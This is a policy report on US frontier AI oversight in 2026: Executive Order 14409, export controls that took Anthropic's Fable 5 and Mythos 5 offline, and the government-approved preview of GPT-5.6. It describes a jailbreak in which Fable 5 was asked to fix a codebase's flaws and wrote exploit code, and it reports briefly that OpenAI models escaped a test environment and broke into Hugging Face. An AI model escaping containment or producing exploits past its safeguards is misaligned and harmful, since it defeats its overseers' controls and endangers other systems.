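Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. The order cites no specific statute for it, and AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, so section 2(d) gives the clearinghouse no power to make a software company issue a patch. The order also calls for binding operational directives from CISA, which civilian federal agencies must follow.

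A tech industry source quoted by Axios was puzzled by the choice of the Treasury and could not see what expertise it had in a field that CISA and NIST normally lead. Ferren suggested that the Treasury may be one of the few places with capacity left after deep cuts to the government's cybersecurity workforce. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had requested no fiscal year 2027 funding specifically for the clearinghouse.

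The order does not connect the clearinghouse to the 30-day window. It does not require an agency that finds flaws with an early model to report them to the clearinghouse, and it has no provision for sharing them with foreign governments.

### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

Mingyan Liu made the fullest objection to how the order designates models in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026). The NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a given model meets it. Nobody outside can check the result, so the people with the technical expertise to notice a mistake have no opportunity to catch it.

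The objection depends partly on an ambiguous sentence. The order tells the agencies to determine the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read strictly, that phrase covers only the threshold, and the order leaves the decision on each model to "the Federal Government". Liu and BGR both take the phrase to cover individual models as well. If the strict reading is right, a different agency could apply the NSA's threshold without any change to the order.

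Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, as outside assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu considered the cost manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. The centres have secure facilities and do not rely on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking. Adding an assessor would also take time, and the order allows only 30 days.

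Scale AI keeps the questions in its chemistry benchmark private. James Sanders of CNAS noted that evaluators often withhold their questions but still routinely publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks. He added that a secret threshold gives officials more discretion over which models to cover and therefore requires more trust in those officials. His colleague Daniel Remler questioned why CAISI did not have the central role, and thought that giving it to an intelligence agency might send allies the wrong message about American technology. However, one person who spoke to Cai and colleagues said that industry officials had pushed for the intelligence community to lead the reviews.

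Liu also objected that the order has no criteria for trusted partners, and proposed that NIST publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs.

### What the order leaves open

The order does not specify when the 30 days start. Suppose a developer plans to give partners a model on October 1, and the NSA takes until September 10 to decide that the model is covered. If the window ends on the planned release date, the agencies have 21 days. If the agencies are entitled to 30 days from the day they get access, the partners wait until October 10. The order sets no deadline for the NSA's decision, so a slow designation could delay a developer longer than the window would.

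The order also leaves unclear what happens on day 31. Just Security noted that the government's access might end or continue by agreement, and that a model might stay with officials and a few partners indefinitely. The order has no procedure for a model that the agencies judge too dangerous to release. Mitchell reported before the signing that officials were postponing that question. Under the order's text, the developer could release such a model on day 31 over the agencies' objections.

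The order gives developers no way to appeal a designation, as Christopher Koopman complained. Lawyers at Linklaters warned that developers may not know where the threshold lies. A designation does not itself oblige a developer to do anything, so the lack of an appeal matters mainly if the government can punish developers in other ways for refusing to cooperate. Caleb Withers of CNAS thought developers would bear that possibility in mind. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, and that designation was still in force when Trump signed the order.

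The window also fails to cover internal use, because it applies only to models the developer plans to release. A company can use a powerful model for its own research for months. Sanders warned that the order could encourage developers to keep more of their models in-house.

The clause against licensing covers only section 3, so it does not restrict powers that officials hold under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two of Anthropic's models. A president can also revise or repeal an executive order at any time, as Linklaters noted. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observed that section 3 itself creates a government benchmark for telling when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

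## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Executive Order 14409 was issued, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two models that Anthropic had already released. It acted under export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, rather than using the order's 30-day window. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

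### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. The public got Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, and a small number of Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with fewer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. In the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026), a person close to the company said that the government had also approved the release.

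Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards, and officials learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Both models were offline by midnight.

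Anthropic's technical staff negotiated with officials almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 US institutions. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

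| Period | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | A small number of Glasswing partners | The public, worldwide |
| June 12 to 26 | Offline | Offline |
| June 26 to 30 | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff | Offline |
| From July 1 | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting | The public, worldwide |

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, even though it is the more dangerous product. That order makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models, because Anthropic and the government had vetted every organisation on the Mythos 5 access list, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

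### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter gave only a general reason. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, Dawn reported. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, gave a fuller public account. He said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model, and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares his account with Anthropic's.

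Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. On June 12 it described the technique as asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If the results are right, attackers could still use other models to do everything described in the Amazon report after Fable 5 was switched off.

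Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but other people could run most of the same models, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position. The comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and officials may have worried that a better jailbreak would reach the underlying model's stronger hacking abilities. Anthropic itself says that no safeguard is likely to be perfect, although nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

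Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that issued the letter, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, and said the action "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covered the original safeguards, CAISI's technical findings alone do not explain the shutdown.

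The fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging work more often.

### Treating access as an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover technology as well as physical goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a company in San Francisco gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in the same office, it has exported the code to Canada. The rule does not treat US permanent residents as foreign.

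Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to particular buyers in China, but never on this scale.

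The letter cited two authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a provision of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user.

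The second provision applies to specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to the whole world. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis, and called the worldwide scope unprecedented.

Commerce's use of the 2018 act raises a procedural problem. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters, unlike licences, do not need one. His answer covered the requirements for the letters but not the act's requirements, which the members had asked about.

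The hardest legal question is what Anthropic would be exporting when a foreigner uses its model. It could be the weights, the answers or access to the model.

The weights fit export law best because they are the technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer queries the model, so a control on weights would affect almost no one except the company's foreign employees.

The models' answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A working cyberattack might meet that definition. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter controls the models and does not mention particular answers. The letter also does not identify the controlled items that the models would help someone build.

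Commerce's position is weakest on access. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat remote use of software as outside export control, and they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January the House had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

Commerce could answer that access can amount to a transfer through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review replies with an analogy to software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the finished program, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model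 a controlled release.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework "facially plausible" but doubted that remote use counted as an export. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 to have the directive struck down, and the case was still pending when Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

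### Why everyone lost access

The letter did not forbid Americans to use either model, and Anthropic could have applied for licences to serve foreigners. But the requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic did not know the citizenship of hundreds of millions of its users. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that people signing up for a cloud service typically give an email address, and that the provider sees an internet address that a cheap tool can disguise. Even a perfect location check would not have been enough, because the rule also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French citizen working in Chicago. Mistakes carried criminal penalties, so a complete shutdown was the safe way to comply.

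Shutting down might not have been the only option for Mythos 5. The model had a small number of known, vetted customers, so Anthropic could in principle have asked each of them to keep foreign employees away from it, but any such arrangement would have taken longer than one Friday evening. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggests in passing that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose.

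Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so it can collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. This might make it easier to apply a future nationality rule to foreigners alone. Such a rule would spare American users, so a government could impose it with less difficulty.

### Foreign customers, staff and allies

Foreign customers of Fable 5 at first lost the same access as Americans. Legion's complaint shows how poorly the rule fitted an ordinary business. Legion is an American legal software company with employees in Canada, so it could not have kept using the model normally even if Anthropic had managed to separate its users by nationality.

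Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too, which Rozenshtein warned could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. The June 26 letter exempted them and the foreign employees of every approved organisation, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Access then depended more on whether the user's employer was approved than on the user's nationality. For example, a German engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American bank but not at a bank in Frankfurt.

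Allied organisations fared worst. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic said that the directive did not affect its other models, so Glasswing partners still using the older Mythos Preview presumably kept access to it. Those that had moved to Mythos 5 lost access in the middle of their defensive work.

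According to Semafor, officials were also worried because they thought Anthropic had given Mythos to at least one organisation with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. They could have dealt with that by removing one company, but on June 26 they approved only US organisations, which also kept out foreign partners with no such links.

Foreign partners were still waiting for access after the controls ended. From June 30, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to restore Mythos 5 to international members of Glasswing, but it said that day that it was still coordinating with the government to do so. The rest of the delay therefore came from negotiation, as it had in April, when the White House opposed adding 70 companies.

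### How the controls differed from the 30-day window

The June controls were compulsory and had no time limit, whereas the window in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days. The controls also came after the public had started using Fable 5, while the order's window comes before release. The order ranks recipients by role and does not mention nationality. The June 12 letter made no distinction by role, so a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute needed the same licence as an officer in Chinese military intelligence.

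Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, less than a full window. But withdrawing a product, unlike delaying its release, disrupts the work of customers who already rely on it.

The two systems also came to resemble each other. Lutnick's June 26 letter used the order's term, "trusted partners", and put American organisations ahead of everyone else. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its own government-approved list the same day. The main difference was that the order has the developer and the government choose partners together, whereas Lutnick kept the right to change Anthropic's list "at any time".

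Agencies had until early August to set up the order's testing process, which did not exist yet. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) took the directive as a sign that the administration might pre-empt its own testing. Anthropic had given the government early access to Fable 5 anyway, but this did not protect the company from the directive. A 30-day review can miss a jailbreak that someone finds on day 33, so a government that wants to respond to new evidence needs some power to act after release.

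Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they skip the order's process, S&P Global reported. His remark strongly suggests that a developer can't safely refuse the voluntary review. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the June controls turned the framework into de facto licensing. R Street goes further and calls the directive the mandatory preclearance that the order had disclaimed. The June 12 letter was closer to a recall, since Anthropic had launched without needing permission. The June 26 list was more like licensing, because only organisations that officials had approved could use the model.

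In the talks, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, a "significant" allocation of computing power, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. The company presents these commitments as partly a continuation of earlier work, and it might have made some of them without the controls. But it was negotiating while the government kept Anthropic's best products off the market, which is the kind of leverage Loesel had warned about in May.

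### Whether export law suits a temporary delay

The best argument for using export law is its speed. Commerce sent the letter on the day it contacted Anthropic. If the government had to wait for a new regulation, it would act long after attackers had. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that if a jailbreak might give foreigners a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later.

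But stopping first is reasonable only if something forces the second step, and nothing did here. The controls would have lasted until BIS sent another letter, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The House members had to ask what criteria Anthropic needed to meet and who would decide whether it had met them. The delay was short because both sides wanted a quick settlement. A smaller developer, or one with less business at stake in Washington, might have waited far longer.

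Nationality is also a poor guide to risk here. The rule did not target American criminals, and R Street notes that it did not stop Americans from passing the model's answers to foreigners. Allied defenders, meanwhile, lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. A letter limited to the countries in the military-intelligence provision would have matched the law better and spared allies, though Anthropic would still have had to identify those countries' citizens among its users.

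Reddie traces these problems to the design of export law, which governments built to control things that cross borders. A hosted model stays where it is, and only its use crosses the border. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could act in a more orderly way by placing models in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list, and publishing the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models the rule covered, and it would apply to all of them equally. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards and the process instead. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent process.

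## The government-approved preview of GPT-5.6

On June 26, 2026, the day Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 customers. It had planned a public release that day, but officials asked it to start with a small group. The public got the model 13 days later. OpenAI had received no order, unlike Anthropic two weeks earlier, so this release is a better test of whether a developer can turn down a "voluntary" request.

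### From request to release

OpenAI had been discussing the model with the administration since before Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request to limit its release came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, although Kevin Hassett's April remark about Mythos Preview leaves some doubt about that.

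On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the limited preview. He also spoke that day with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI's own tests partly support that description. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the most powerful of three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing while producing a third as much text. Sol also found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, but it did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Cyber Critical", a danger threshold in its safety rules.

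OpenAI also held back the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, during the preview. Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public, so fear of another model like Mythos is a weaker explanation for its delay. OpenAI has not said whether officials asked it to delay all three versions or whether it preferred to launch them together.

OpenAI did not name any of the roughly 20 customers, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). It called them "trusted partners and organizations" and let them use the models through Codex, its coding tool, and through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Some outsiders had already been using GPT-5.6. Pietro Schirano, who runs MagicPath AI, had tested it for months, and Theo Browne of T3 Chat wrote that he had "lost access" to it, according to Axios'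 *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The restriction may therefore have taken the model away from some early testers and kept new customers waiting.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the customer list. The Information reported that Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI described a looser process to them, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback. In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. None of these accounts gives an example of a customer that officials turned down.

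CAISI continued testing during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. All three versions became generally available on July 9.

Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* pointed out that the wait was much shorter than the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. But the order's 30 days come before trusted partners receive a model, and GPT-5.6's partners were already using it while CAISI ran its tests. Officials delayed the public release instead. They had also previewed the model's abilities before June 26, so they had more than 13 days to consider it.

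OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It wrote that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long ...", because the delay kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and "global partners". It called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

### Whether OpenAI could have refused

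Many critics concluded that a request like this is effectively a mandate. They argue that developers expect punishment if they refuse, that the government decides when they may release their models, and that no rule lets them appeal. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this case most fully.

There is a good deal of mostly indirect evidence for the expectation of punishment. OpenAI agreed to the preview about two weeks after the June 12 directive forced its main rival's best models off the market. The Center for American Progress calls that directive an implicit threat to every later frontier model. Industry representatives were wary even of asking the White House to explain its policy, in case they too were hit with export controls, according to Politico reporting summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond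 to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). One adviser to the large developers described them as "walking on eggshells".

OpenAI called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability", which implies that it expected the public to wait longer for the model if it refused.

Government contracts give officials another way to apply pressure. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, observed that the leading developers already sell to federal agencies and want to sell more. They had seen the consequences of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, including an order that agencies stop using the company's technology. An agency could require bidders to take part in model reviews, or rate them higher for doing so. A presidential memorandum issued within days of the executive order also told defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful,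 with companies that repeatedly acted against its AI policies. Tillipman's article appeared before news of the GPT-5.6 request, so it explains why a developer might comply but does not show that contracts influenced OpenAI in this case.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate. It was already talking to officials before the June 12 directive, and Altman had written that the executive order "gets the balance right". Just Security argued that the largest developers benefit from a partnership with the White House because it lets them help decide who counts as a trusted partner and protects their lead over smaller competitors. An OpenAI executive had told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations.

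Even if OpenAI wanted some form of government testing, it was reluctant to accept this one. Altman announced the preview on X with the words "Bad news" and told staff it was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI probably accepted the request partly because of what had happened to Anthropic. Since it did accept, the episode cannot show what the consequences of refusing would have been.

### Who decided the release date

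The White House denied that it had cleared GPT-5.6 for release. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the executive order's clause against licensing and said the tests and meetings were voluntary.

This is probably correct as a statement of the law, since the order gives officials no veto, but it is less convincing as an account of what happened. OpenAI gave up its planned launch date at the government's request. Altman then said that the company had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). Smillie also reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, so the phrase did not come only from an anonymous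 source. The order's disclaimer does not settle the matter, because it withholds the power to license but does not stop officials from making requests.

OpenAI may still have had some say over the date. In his June 25 memo, Altman hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", and it came exactly two weeks later. This may have been luck, but it suggests that the two sides had a rough timetable in mind from the start. Officials, however, controlled whether the release went ahead on June 26, and OpenAI waited for their agreement before setting a new date.

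### Nothing to appeal against

According to Roytburg and Nolan, critics warned that an informal system with no published criteria or appeal process lets the government favour some companies over others. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a Mythos-level model approved.

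The executive order creates no enforceable rights and offered OpenAI no help. In a briefing covered by *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the government was not following the order's procedure for GPT-5.6 because the agencies had not finished designing that procedure.

Companies can challenge a formal measure in court. A customer sued over the June 12 directive, and according to Tillipman a court temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. OpenAI had no such measure to challenge, because it had agreed to a request. Customers left off the list were in a worse position, because a bank that wanted GPT-5.6, for example, could not find out whether officials had objected to it or OpenAI had never proposed it.

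The lack of an appeal does not by itself prove that a mandate exists, though, because a developer that could safely ignore a request would not need to appeal. This part of the argument therefore depends on developers expecting punishment if they ignore a request.

That expectation is plausible enough to make "de facto licensing" a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the wider pattern a "backdoor licensing regime", and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request as proof that officials had not simply singled out Anthropic. The comparison with licensing is limited, however, because a licensing agency can forbid a release, while officials here obtained a two-week delay from a company that had already decided to work with them.

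### No statute behind pre-clearance

Officials may have made a request because they had no power to require compliance. Just Security argued that the administration could lawfully require permits for new models only by invoking an existing statute or persuading Congress to pass one. The executive order cites no statute for its review process. Just Security expected the courts to immediately block a permit system that lacked a plausible legal basis, and thought that even a Supreme Court majority aligned with Trump would not rush to approve one.

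That prediction became more believable in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, thought the decision might limit presidential power well beyond trade. But the justices were divided, and Del Terzo considered the future of the "major questions doctrine" far from settled. The doctrine requires courts to look for clear authority from Congress before they let the executive decide matters of great economic or political importance. Controlling the release of the country's most valuable software would be a strong candidate for that scrutiny.

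Two existing bodies of law come close to authorizing pre-clearance, but neither does. Export controls cover transfers to foreigners, so they don't authorize the government to stop an American company from selling a model to Americans, even though the June directive had that effect.

Procurement law lets the government set conditions on what it buys, and those conditions can spread. Tillipman's example is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving the security of cloud services. It began as guidance from the White House budget office, became in practice a requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and later became law. Contractors also pass federal conditions on to their suppliers, so a developer could face them without signing a government contract. But a developer willing to give up both direct and indirect federal business could release a model without meeting them.

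No statute gives the White House a general power to grant permissions, which supports its statement that it grants none. The lack of a statute also helps explain the critics' complaint about secrecy. By only making requests, officials avoid a lawsuit in which a judge would ask what authority they had.

Congress could grant the authority, but a licensing law might face a First Amendment challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include protections for speech. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6's weights private, so the problem would be more pressing for a developer that wanted to publish its model's weights.

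### The case for a short delay

The government's request for more time was sensible, even if it was hard for OpenAI to refuse. In late June, the agencies had more than a month left to finish the order's framework, and OpenAI had a model that came close to Mythos Preview at hacking. Officials could have let it launch without further checks or used export controls again, but asking for time was the mildest way to get more testing done.

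The timing also suited OpenAI because its human testers were due to continue for about two more weeks. The company had already used 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attacks against its own safeguards. It gave its own safety reason for the phased release, writing that benchmarks cannot capture every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools.

Altman told CNBC afterwards that government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick". He called officials' technical abilities "impressive" and said he expected the next release to go more smoothly. He had reason to be polite, since OpenAI would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. He gave no details of the "many changes", and neither OpenAI nor CAISI has described a flaw that the extra fortnight uncovered. The benefit is therefore much harder to judge than in 2025, when OpenAI described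 specific attacks that CAISI had found and how the company had stopped them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, called case-by-case decisions by the White House "maximally terrible" but wrote that the first few weeks of a delay are mostly "free", because developers need that time for other things and often rush their releases. The company can also keep training its next model in the meantime. Mowshowitz estimated that American developers were about nine months ahead of Chinese ones, so a two-month release process would cut the lead in publicly available models to seven months. He would start to worry about much longer delays.

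Ball disagreed about the cost. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, he argued that developers earn back the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period. If the period lasts three months, a 13-day delay takes up about a seventh of it. The loss would be smaller if officials delayed competing models equally. Ball has since discussed his move to OpenAI in Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, which is a reason for some caution about his sympathy for the company's finances. His reasoning still applies to any developer whose rivals release on time.

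### Too much control or too little

Some critics oppose government approval in any form. Lyons (2026) criticized the idea in May, before the order existed, in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Lyons argued that regulators can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, while a language model can behave in ways that even its developer cannot predict, so official approval would give people a false sense of security. Lyons preferred to rely on companies' own caution, as with Project Glasswing, and on lawsuits when models cause harm.

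He also warned that established companies can absorb the cost of a review more easily than start-ups. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI could station experts in Washington throughout the talks and send its chief executive to speak with two cabinet secretaries, which a company of 30 people could not do.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute worried about favouritism. In the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he said that bringing down Anthropic seemed to have become a priority for the administration, and warned about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors". The request to OpenAI ten days later weakens the first claim, since officials also restricted a company with better relations with the White House. Favouritism is still a danger, though, because secret criteria would make it hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the example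 of an administration that secretly lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while making the Democratic National Committee wait.

Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process "almost vibes-based" and said in late June that it had produced "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Any such moratorium was brief, since Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models the week GPT-5.6 became public.

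Khan also complained that the government had done too little, having dismissed the risks for so long that it had not hired the experts it needed. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that the order's benchmark gives model review a stronger foundation than President Biden's 2023 order did, but that its clause against licensing "slams the door" on the kind of mandatory review that medicines go through.

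The GPT-5.6 preview gives this second group some support. Officials got what they wanted because OpenAI cooperated and had a lot to lose. A developer with less at stake in Washington might have launched on schedule. The public also learned almost nothing about the results. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were choosing who got the model with "No law. No process. No oversight." Like the Center for American Progress, she objects to how the administration used its influence but still wants the government to have a formal role.

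## The unpublished framework and the choice of trusted partners

The agencies were still designing the executive order's procedure when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026. They finished by August 1. Officials went through the resulting framework with selected companies on August 4 but did not publish it, and in November they were still refusing to release it.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from anonymous people who attended the August 4 meetings or heard about them. A few facts come from a more reliable source, an index of withheld records that ONCD sent to a nonprofit group on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index, which describes each record without revealing its contents.

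| Reported feature | Basis |
|---|---|
| Seven pages, dated July 31, with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | The government's index |
| Up to 30 days of government access | The executive order, and anonymous sources |
| Covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks | Anonymous sources |
| Exempts open-weight models | Anonymous sources |
| Requires secure storage and detailed access logs | Anonymous sources |
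| Officials from several offices share the review | Anonymous sources |

### What companies heard on August 4

Axios reported that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". "National security risk" may also cover models that could help someone build a biological weapon, whereas the executive order's threshold is based only on hacking ability. Theresa Payton, a White House official under President George W. Bush, said that no one had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box", Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal.

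Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model reveals more about the product customers will use but leaves the developer less time to change it. In 2025, by contrast, British testers worked on OpenAI's prototype safeguards for about two months before launch. A late review can also miss dangers that arise during development. In July, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that an unreleased model was partly responsible.

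OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already influenced the text by commenting jointly on a draft, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked the government not to interfere with A/B testing during development, in which a developer compares how people respond to different versions of a model, and the White House agreed. Developers may test many versions this way, so reviewing each one separately could have delayed routine work.

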